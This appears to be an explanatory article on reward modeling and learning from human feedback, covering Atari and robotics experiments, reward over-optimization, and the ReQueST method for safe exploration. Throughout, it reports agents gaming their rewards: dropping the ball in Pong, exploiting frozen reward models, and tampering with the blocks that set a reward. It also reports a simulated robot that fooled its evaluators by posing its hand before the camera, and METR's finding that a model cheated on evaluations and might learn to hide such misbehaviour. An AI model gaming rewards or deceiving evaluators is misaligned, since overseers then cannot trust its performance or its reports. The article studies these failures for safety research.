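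*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) suggests training agents to minimize their worst expected regret, instead of the usual approach of maximizing their average reward over many environments. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have gotten. If the coin is in an unusual place in only a few levels, an agent can ignore those levels and still have a good average. Minimizing the worst expected regret gives these rare levels more weight, because the agent's regret is high when it ignores the coin there.

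The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization in its formal model, while maximizing the average does not. In simple grid worlds, existing training methods based on regret were also more robust, though they did not always find the policies the theory requires. The approach still needs training environments in which the proxy and the real goal reward different behaviour.

### Ten proposed remedies

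Leike and colleagues matched their ten remedies to the five obstacles as follows:

| Remedy | Amount of feedback | Feedback distribution | Reward hacking | Unacceptable outcomes | Reward–result gap |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Online feedback | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Off-policy feedback | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Using existing data | ✓ | | | | |
| Hierarchical feedback | ✓ | | | | |
| Natural language | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
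| Planning with a learned world model | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Side-constraints | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Adversarial training | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Uncertainty estimates | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Inductive bias | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |

With online feedback, the user keeps giving feedback while the agent trains, as in basic reward modeling, and can close loopholes as the agent finds them. In early experiments, agents learned to exploit reward models that no longer received feedback. The user cannot watch everything, so Leike and colleagues hoped that agents would help decide when they need feedback.

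A regularly updated reward model can still make errors on the highest-scoring outputs, where errors influence training most. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies reward models retrained over several rounds, points out that comparing average scores can miss these errors. It therefore compares the whole distribution of scores from each new reward model with that of a reference model.

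Online feedback also comes too late to prevent the first disaster. With off-policy feedback, the user judges situations that the agent has not visited. A network could generate videos of such situations, but the videos might be incomprehensible or leave out important details. Leike and colleagues thought verbal descriptions might work better, since people learn about many dangers from stories. DeepMind researchers later tested feedback on hypothetical behavior.

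Such feedback is most useful to an agent that plans ahead. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses these predictions to compare plans. The reward model can then score a plan before the agent carries it out. A cleaning robot might predict that mopping a corner would soak a computer, and avoid the corner because the reward model gives that outcome a low score. The user could also give feedback on predicted outcomes before the agent acts.

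Planning can also remove an incentive to tamper with the reward model. An office-cleaning robot might be able to replace its reward model with one that always gives 100 points. This plan scores well if the robot evaluates the predicted future with the new reward model, but badly if it uses its current one, because the office will still be dirty. Using the current reward model works only if that model is sound and the robot predicts the consequences correctly.

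Side-constraints block certain actions completely, however large the later reward. A large penalty may not be enough, because the agent may be able to make up for it later. Suppose an action loses the agent 50 points but lets it gain 10 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action's return is −50 + 0.9 × 100 = 40, so the agent should prefer it to a safe option worth 10. But someone has to know which actions could lead to unacceptable outcomes. Leike and colleagues suggest that assistants trained by recursive reward modeling could help the user with this.

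Adversarial training usually teaches a network to handle inputs designed to fool it. Leike and colleagues propose a broader version, in which agents search for weaknesses in the reward model, much as companies hire security experts to attack their own systems. The user reviews the failures and adds them to the feedback. Even if this works, it may require more labels than the user can provide.

Uncertainty estimates could reduce the number of labels needed. A developer can train several reward models on the same feedback and compare their scores. Scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 and scores of −2, 5 and 9 both average 4, but the wide spread in the second set is a reason to ask the user. When the reward models disagree, the agent can also ask for help or choose a safer action. According to Leike and colleagues, the uncertainty estimates available in 2018 were not good enough to handle unfamiliar inputs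 reliably, which is where an agent would need them most. Caution could also keep the agent in the state that gives 1 point per step, because it is most uncertain about the state it has never visited.

An inductive bias is a tendency to generalize in one way when the data would allow several. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not settled whether color or shape mattered. A reward model's bias can be just as important, because common types of network extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data and so can give an extreme input an enormous reward.

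The other remedies make feedback cheaper or more informative. For example, films and books contain a lot of information about what people want. Leike and colleagues estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million. Hierarchical feedback lets a user judge the details and the overall result separately. Written instructions are a natural way for people to say what they want, and developers can deliver them through a separate channel that is harder to fake than signs the agent sees in its environment.

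### Grounds for trust

Even if these remedies work, developers still need evidence that a particular agent is aligned. Leike and colleagues describe five ways to get it, beginning with the design of the system. Because reward modeling separates the goal from the behavior, developers can check the reward model against the user's feedback before judging the policy. They could also split the policy into two parts, so that one writes a readable plan and the other carries it out once the user has approved it.

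Developers can also test the system on data and simulated environments that they kept out of training, or have someone try to provoke bad behavior. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a network in terms people can understand. Leike and colleagues considered most networks black boxes at the time but saw progress in visualizing their internal states and translating them into words.

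Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a network has a specified property. By 2018, researchers had verified networks with over a million parameters, which is tiny compared with today's language models. But to prove that an agent behaves well, someone has to specify what behaving well means, which was the original problem. A network could learn the specification from people's feedback, though the proof would then be only as useful as the specification is accurate. An agent trained to pass verification may also learn to exploit flaws in the specification.

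The most ambitious option is a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, such as a limit on how many errors to expect after a given amount of training data. Leike and colleagues saw a "dire lack" of such guarantees for popular kinds of deep learning.

They hoped these methods would make it possible to issue safety certificates, which are evidence that could convince an outsider to trust a system. A certificate might be a proof that a computer can check, evidence about how the network works, or a score on a secret test held by a third party. Developers could use certificates to show regulators that they had followed the rules, or to reassure competitors and reduce the pressure to race.

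METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be to interpret a test score. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

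METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehavior was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. A test alone could not show whether a model had stopped misbehaving or was concealing it. A safety certificate based on a good score would therefore need other evidence, such as an understanding of the model's internal workings.

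### Experiments with a hidden reward

Leike and colleagues said their research direction was ready for experiments because existing games could serve as tests. A game's score is a known reward function that researchers can hide from the agent. They imitate a user with a program that uses the score to pick the better of two clips. After training, they compare both the reward model and the agent's play with the real score.

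The comparison can show whether a failure comes from the reward model or from a reward–result gap. The researchers can also vary the number of labels, stop the feedback partway through or add mistakes to it, and measure the effect of each change. They can produce thousands of labels without paying anyone.

However, a program that reads the score needs no help to judge the results, so experiments that use one as the user test basic reward modeling but do not show whether assistants would help a person judge something harder. To test that, researchers could give a human user only part of the information, have assistants report on the rest, and use the hidden score to check whether the user's judgments improved. The first experiments, which began in 2017, tested basic reward modeling on Atari games and simulated robots.

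## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017–2018

The experiments behind the 2018 proposal began with a June 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. A 2018 follow-up added human demonstrations. Leike and Legg worked on both papers, in which agents learned to play Atari games without access to the score.

### Training on short clips

Christiano and colleagues first made sure the agents could learn the goal only from people's comparisons of clips. They covered the score on the screen with a black background. They also withheld the signals that a game had ended or a robot had fallen over, because an agent can learn from those signals that something has gone wrong.

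The policy, the reward model and the software that picked clips for the person ran in parallel, so the agent kept playing while the person was deciding. In the Atari games, the researchers collected 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's play before training began, then asked for comparisons less and less often as training went on. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, which gave enough weight to the agent's current behavior.

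The researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and used the average of their normalized outputs as the reward. To choose pairs for people to compare, the software drew ten times as many as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation of the reward model's uncertainty, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

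### Results with people and with a program

Contractors did most of the labeling. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and for Atari they also played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they could see. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so a whole run took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

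The researchers also ran versions with synthetic labels, in which a program picked whichever clip had earned more of the real reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as walking or keeping a pendulum upright, agents trained on 700 labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward, perhaps because the reward model rewarded both good results and the behavior that usually leads to them. Human labels were usually a little less effective than synthetic ones, but they were more effective for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

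The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or nearly matched score-trained agents in BeamRider and Pong, but never matched them in Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels mostly did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels.

In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the game's score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress toward passing. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got beyond the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* described the failures more strongly than the paper did, saying that in games like Q*bert and Breakout the system "failed to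 work at all." Each result with human labels came from a single run, so some of the differences between games could be due to chance.

In their best-known result, the researchers trained a one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in the game Enduro to stay level with the traffic. The researchers gave the feedback themselves. Because these tasks had no existing reward function, they could judge the results only by watching.

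Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of Atari training cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little. The labeling estimate depends on comparisons that a non-expert can make in a few seconds.

### Starting from demonstrations

An agent learns very little from comparisons of its behavior if it never does anything worth comparing. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore started the agent off with recordings of an expert game tester playing three to nine episodes of each game.

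The agent first learned to imitate the expert. It then played by itself, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from its play. The reward model trained on these labels, and the agent then trained on the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards attached. The main training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, with new comparisons after each round. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, and others used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. Even under the full schedule, the annotator saw at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.7%.

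In one version, the software also paired each of the first clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the expert's clip as the better one. This added 1,000 labels without taking any human time. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because they found it no better than picking clips at random.

The researchers compared their agents with ones that only imitated the expert. According to the paper's abstract, the new method outperformed imitation in seven of the nine games, but the detailed results list Private Eye as the only exception, which would make eight. In six games, the new method did better under every condition, including the one with the fewest labels. In Private Eye, training on comparisons made the agent much worse unless the software also added labels from the demonstrations.

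The following table shows average scores for the expert, agents trained with 6,800 synthetic labels plus the automatic ones, and agents trained with the same learning algorithm but using the real score.

| Game | Expert | Agent with learned reward | Agent with real score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
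| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro, which an agent could not have reached by imitating the expert. But the expert was weak in both games and lost at Pong by an average of eight points. In most of the other games, the agents stayed far below the expert. The comparison with agents trained on the real score is also uneven, because those agents, shown in the last column, received a reward at every step.

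Demonstrations helped most where exploration was hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Enduro, where the agent soon outplayed the expert, the demonstrations hurt its performance.

### Where the learned reward did not match the score

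Ibarz and colleagues knew the real score, so they checked the reward models by plotting predicted reward against points earned over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. Models trained on synthetic labels generally matched the score well, especially over the longer stretches.

The main weakness of comparisons was that they did not show how much better one outcome was than another. An annotator who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same label as one who prefers 100 points to 10. To learn the difference, the reward model needs other comparisons that happen to link 11 points and 100. This contributed to the poor result in Seaquest, in which a submarine has to bring divers to the surface. The comparisons did not show how much more a full load of divers was worth than shooting enemies. The agent never learned to surface, because the reward from extra time to shoot outweighed the small penalty for ending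 the game.

Reward models trained on human labels matched the game score poorly in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then benefit from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, though the game doesn't deduct points for this, and the agent became passive. The annotators also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this preference created "reward pits," where the agent repeated fruitless behavior.

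Judged by the game score, the annotators got 5% to 10% of the labels wrong. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

An agent can score poorly at an Atari game and still do what the user wants. Someone who marks down deaths may want a careful player, and then the score is the wrong measure of success. Dropping the ball in Pong is a clearer failure, since the annotators presumably liked hits because they keep the ball in play. The agent treated this sensible hint about how to play as the goal.

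### When the feedback stops

Both groups tested what happens when the reward model stops learning while the agent continues. For this test, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the real reward, and agents that maximized it could behave bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

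Early play may contain too few examples of good play for the reward model to learn from. Ibarz and colleagues ran a test that avoided this problem. For each game, they froze the reward model from their best run after it had learned from the full schedule of labels, then trained a new agent from scratch on its rewards. The new agent should have learned more easily than the first, which had started with a much worse reward model.

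The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The training curves for these three games show the predicted reward rising while the game score collapses. The agent became very good at maximizing a reward that no longer corresponded to the game, which is a case of reward gaming. If it had failed to learn, its predicted reward would have stayed low too.

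Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of these loopholes to timing errors. A reward model that matches the score well over long stretches may still give reward slightly too early or too late on a scale of a second or two. For example, if it gives reward just before the character touches a key, the agent can step back and forth beside the key and collect the reward each time.

The same reward model had worked for the first agent because the annotator kept labeling clips of that agent's behavior. Whenever the agent started to exploit a mistake in the reward model, clips of the exploit appeared in the comparisons, and the annotator marked them down. The new agent could find other mistakes, and nobody was correcting them. A good run therefore shows only that the reward model was good enough for the agent trained alongside it, and a developer cannot count on it to work for another agent.

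How quickly online feedback corrects a mistake depends on how often the agent exploits it. The full schedule provides feedback on about 50 pairs of clips per 100,000 steps early in the main training, falling to about 5 pairs, or ten clips, by the end. If an exploit takes up a tenth of the agent's play by then, the chance that at least one of ten random clips shows it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it takes up a hundredth, the chance is about 10%. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily during online training as the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. But they found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that online feedback was effective in preventing it in Atari games.

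This was close to a best case for online feedback. The frozen models almost certainly came from runs with synthetic labels, because the researchers chose the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. The program that produces synthetic labels reads the score, so it will mark down any clip in which an exploit earns fewer points, while a person has to notice the exploit first.

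Researchers later measured the same pattern, now called over-optimization, in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and found that optimizing too hard against a model trained on its labels hurts the true objective. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much additional data helps. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The largest gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%.

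Retraining the reward model also helps, as in the Atari experiments, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports that the improvement levels off after about three rounds and that over-optimization never disappears completely. Some flaws in a reward model do not lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every output by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

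### Learning from examples of a finished task

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model on pictures of finished tasks instead of comparisons. Their agent moved colored blocks around a small grid, following instructions such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks." The reward model took an instruction and a picture of the grid as input and estimated the chance that the task was complete. The agent got a reward of 1 whenever the estimate was above 50%.

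The examples of success came from a dataset of instructions paired with finished grids, and the examples of failure were grids the agent had produced. This causes trouble once the agent gets good, because many of the grids labeled as failures are then successes. Bahdanau and colleagues got their best results by discarding the 75% of the agent's grids that the reward model rated highest and training on the rest.

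The agent carried out 99.5% of instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. For shapes like the L, the researchers wrote no reward function and checked 200 attempts by eye. The agent succeeded in 58% of these attempts. Its success rate was 92% on grids with four blocks and 24% on grids with eight, where blocks of the wrong color got in the way.

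They also tested whether a reward model would still be useful when the policy it had trained no longer worked well. When they made the red squares immovable, the agent's success on instructions involving them fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the old, frozen reward model raised it to 69.3%. This supports Leike and colleagues' case for learning the goal separately from how to achieve it. Using a frozen reward model had been disastrous in Hero, but the grid world was much simpler, and the agent was adjusting skills it already had instead of starting from scratch.

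### Tasks that people could judge alone

Leike and colleagues cite all three papers as prototypes of reward modeling. Together they show that a reward model can learn a goal from feedback on a tiny share of an agent's behavior, and that an agent can then learn to achieve that goal. This is evidence for Assumption 1, but only in small, artificial worlds. According to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Amodei, a co-author of both Atari papers, said the results had so far been confined to very simple environments.

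Much of the feedback came from programs rather than people. Most of Ibarz and colleagues' runs used synthetic labels, and Bahdanau and colleagues generated their pictures of finished shapes with a program. The real score was available in most tasks, so the researchers could see when a reward model had gone wrong and choose the best run.

The people who gave feedback could usually tell in a few seconds, without help, which of two clips was better, even in games they played badly. This fits Assumption 2, that judging is easier than doing, but the experiments did not include tasks that people cannot judge alone, for which Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling.

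OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences*, about the 2017 paper, describes a simulated robot that fooled its evaluators. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers noticed the trick and fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the evaluators. In recursive reward modeling, an assistant agent would provide that kind of help, for instance by reporting whether the hand was touching the object, but none of these experiments used trained agents to help people evaluate other agents.

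## Learning about unsafe states from imagined behavior, 2019–2022

In the Atari experiments, people could rate a mistake poorly only after the agent had made it. Outside games, feedback at that point can come too late to prevent harm. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the example of driving a mobile robot into a ditch. Researchers call the problem of learning about such dangers without causing them "safe exploration".

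Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 that users could judge situations the agent has not visited. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turned this suggestion into a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization." Reddy worked on it as an intern at DeepMind, with Leike and Legg among his co-authors. The paper addresses a hard version of the problem, in which the agent starts with no information about how its environment works, what the user wants or which states are unsafe.

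### How ReQueST works

ReQueST starts from off-policy data, meaning recordings of the environment that do not come from the agent in training. Reddy and colleagues recorded random actions to keep their experiments simple, but noted that developers could instead use safe demonstrations by experts or records of past failures.

Two models learn from these recordings. One generates plausible starting states, and the other, called the dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Together they form a rough simulator that turns a starting state and a list of actions into an imagined trajectory, a sequence of states and actions that never took place.

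The user looks at imagined trajectories and labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the reward model averages their predictions. Each label has a fixed reward. In one experiment these were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the networks on average rate a step as 60% likely to be good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe, its reward is:

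0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.4

A one-in-ten chance of danger is therefore enough to put the agent off a step that is probably good.

After each round of labels, the software retrains the networks and makes new trajectories for the user to label. The user can stop when the behavior with the highest predicted reward looks good and the behavior with the lowest looks bad. This lets the user inspect the reward model before any agent acts on it.

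An agent enters the real environment only after this. It uses the dynamics model and the reward model to compare plans, carries out the start of the best one, and then plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

### Choosing which behavior to ask about

Most imagined trajectories would teach the reward model little. Ideally, the software would pick the one whose labels would most improve the final agent, but calculating that would mean averaging over every possible trajectory. ReQueST instead searches for the trajectory τ that maximizes a simpler quantity:

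J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J(τ) estimates how useful the user's labels would be, p(τ) is the probability that the simulator assigns to the trajectory, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight given to realism.

Suppose one imagined trajectory shows a car jumping from the road into the middle of a field, with J = 5 and log p = −20. Another shows it steering off the road, with J = 3 and log p = −5. If λ, the weight on realism, is 0, the software picks the jump, which has the higher J. If λ is 0.2, the jump scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the steering scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the software picks the steering. The user may get clips that make no sense if λ is too low, and gets only clips of ordinary driving if it is too high.

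Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J, each producing a different kind of query. The examples in the table come from Car Racing, a driving game.

| What the software looks for | What it is meant to catch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the four networks | Cases where a label is likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Bad behavior that the reward model overrates | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
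| Low predicted reward | Dangers that are rare in the data, and mistaken ideas of what is dangerous | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Novelty | Behavior unlike anything the user has labeled | The car stands still, because it is moving in most of the data |

The software measures disagreement by how far each network's prediction is from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two networks give a 90% chance that a step is unsafe and the other two give 10%, the disagreement is about 0.37. If all four give 50%, the disagreement is zero, and the step may be a borderline case that the user would also find hard to decide.

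Reddy and colleagues illustrate the value of unusual queries with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can switch tracks to hit fewer people. Suppose that in all the recorded cases, one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. A user who wants to minimize deaths and one who objects to steering the train into anyone would label these cases the same way. Their answers differ only when there are more people on the current track and at least one person on the other. Training a reward model on the recorded cases therefore can't reveal which preference the user has, so the software has to generate a case where the two users would disagree.

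The queries with high predicted reward are meant to expose loopholes like those in the frozen Atari reward models while the user can still close them and before the agent can exploit them.

### A trap and a racetrack

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labeled the trajectories using the true reward function. They compared it with two methods that collected labels only for real behavior in the training environment. In one, the agent tried to maximize the reward predicted by the current reward model, as in the 2017 Atari experiments. In the other, it acted at random.

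In the simplest task that included a danger, the agent had to reach a goal region near the lower left of a square and avoid a trap near the upper right. It started in the lower left corner during training, close to the goal, but in the upper right corner during testing, with the trap in its way. The two comparison methods hardly ever reached the trap in training, so they did not learn about it.

ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The other reward models recognized none, and their agents got caught in the trap about 75% of the time and never reached the goal. Leike and Reddy's charts show ReQueST's agent reaching the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts, so it sometimes stayed safe without completing the task.

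The queries also corrected a mistake in the reward model. The first demonstrations went up and to the right to reach the goal, so the reward model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The first queries with high predicted reward were therefore in the upper right corner, far beyond the goal. After the simulated user labeled them neutral, later queries with high predicted reward were in the goal region.

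The researchers deliberately designed this test to strongly favor ReQueST. They wrote the dynamics model by hand, set λ to 0 and made each query a single step from the start to any position, even the far corner, which the agent would need at least 141 steps to reach. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse, because real trajectories were then more informative than imagined ones.

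Car Racing was a harder test because the dynamics model had to learn from images and the starting positions were the same in training and testing. The agent earned reward for driving onto new patches of road and lost some for leaving the road. In Leike and Reddy's charts, ReQueST's reward peaks near 1,700, while the other two methods stay below 1,000. According to Reddy and colleagues, those methods produced repetitive queries that rarely showed the car off the road.

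The most useful kind of query varied by task. In Car Racing, performance fell most when the researchers left out the queries with low predicted reward, which supplied the rare examples of the car leaving the road. In the square, performance fell only when they left out the disagreement queries. The best value of λ also varied. In Car Racing, when the software could choose the imagined images freely, the clips were incomprehensible even with a high λ. The researchers got the best results there by letting it choose only the actions and having the dynamics model predict what followed.

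### Human labelers in a 3D world

Blurry clips can confuse people but not simulated users, so Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with people in a first-person 3D game. The agent had to eat three apples, two in the open and one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, and the agent could fall off the edge.

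Twenty contractors spent eight hours each moving around the game, producing about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds. Their instructions were to go everywhere, look at things from many angles and eat apples only some of the time, because the dynamics model needed to learn about the whole arena. They were also told to be as careful as possible not to fall off. Rahtz and colleagues then trained the dynamics model to predict the video frames that would follow from a series of actions, many steps ahead, so that long imagined clips would stay coherent.

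The feedback took about 10 hours of contractors' time, compared with 160 for the recordings. For each imagined clip, a contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The contractor was to keep the curve at zero when no apple was in view and raise it as the agent approached one. If the agent got too close to the edge, the contractor was to drop the curve straight to the bottom of the scale, even with an apple nearby.

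The contractors drew 500 of these reward sketches for clips of random actions. The software then made 200 more clips by searching for high or low predicted reward, so this experiment used only two of the four kinds of query. In a separate test with the good, neutral and unsafe labels from 2019, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The reward model had very few good examples to learn from, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. The sketches were more informative because they also rewarded getting closer to an apple.

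For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the true reward and a penalty for falling. It learned to eat all three apples, but only after falling off more than 900 times, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of which the contractors caused by accident while making the recordings. ReQueST's agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one, and fell off in about half of its attempts.

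Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent the contractors' mistakes and thought that incentives to be careful could bring the number of falls close to zero. This seems plausible for a simple game. But on a real platform each of those falls could have injured someone, so the method's safety depends on how safely people can already do the task.

In another version, the danger was reward tampering. The game contained two red blocks, and the distance between them determined the ordinary agent's reward. This agent learned to keep its reward high by pushing the blocks as far apart as possible, and it hardly did the task. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could do the task, though it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version. Its result reflects two advantages over the ordinary agent. Its feedback marked the blocks as dangerous, and its reward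 came from the learned reward model, so moving the blocks did not affect it.

ReQueST's agent found a way to game its reward by exploiting a rule the researchers had written by hand, rather than what the contractors had taught it. If its reward had come from the sketches alone, the agent's best strategy would have been to stand next to an apple forever. To prevent this, the rule gave a 100-point bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes collected the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and looking back.

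### What the simulator must contain

ReQueST can gather human feedback only on dangers that its simulator can produce. Experiments can easily hide this limit. In one test, Reddy and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and tested it on digits from 0 to 4. ReQueST performed well on the new digits, but the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten. Developers cannot train a simulator on examples of a danger they do not know about.

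However, the simulator may not need examples of accidents. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained new dynamics models and collected new sketches. The new agents were about as safe as the earlier ones. This makes sense for a cliff, because the contractors gave low scores for being near the edge, and an agent that avoids the edge does not fall.

Some dangers come without such warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor does no damage until it opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues suggested training the dynamics model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalizes to porcelain ones. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends recordings of past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle gently stopping against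 foam barriers. In both cases, someone has to know what the danger is in order to stage a harmless version of it.

A simulator can also misrepresent a danger. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving. They also describe a maze in which a faulty dynamics model lets the agent pass through walls. A user comparing two imagined routes may prefer the one through the wall because it is faster. The feedback then rewards the agent for exploiting the simulator's mistake.

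Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking which of two clips is more physically realistic and using the answers to correct the dynamics model. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace each clip's total reward with the log probability that the dynamics model assigns to the clip. One comparison contains little information about how a whole environment works, so without careful selection of the clips, a model needed about a million comparisons to learn as much as it could from 1,000 recorded steps.

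RENEW collects feedback on the situations in which several dynamics models disagree most. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the software chose situations at random. But a program with access to the true dynamics made the comparisons, and the environments were small. The method also targets only obvious errors, such as solid objects passing through each other. A simulator that slightly underestimates a car's braking distance could still produce video that looks realistic to a person.

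### When people cannot read the video

In the apple experiment, the imagined video was often poor. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colors. Contractors were told to draw a zero if they could not tell what was happening. Zero was also the score for a harmless view of a wall, so the reward model could learn to treat a dangerous scene as neutral if the video was too blurry to show the danger.

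More feedback would probably not have solved this, since the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches. More recordings made the predicted video clearer, but the gains leveled off at around 100,000. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that the design of their dynamics model was the main limit, and expected progress in image generation to help.

Poor video also makes it harder to check an agent before using it. In principle, a developer could watch the agent in the learned simulator and release it only if it behaved well there. Rahtz and colleagues' dynamics models were not accurate enough for this, and the team chose the settings for its reward models by testing the resulting agents in the actual game, which is not an option for a developer who must avoid even one real-world accident.

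### Later ways of producing the queries

Other researchers have looked for more efficient ways to produce imagined behavior. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) takes its queries from the trajectories an agent generates anyway while planning in a learned simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots entirely inside a learned video simulator and separately estimates how well they do the task and how much danger they cause.

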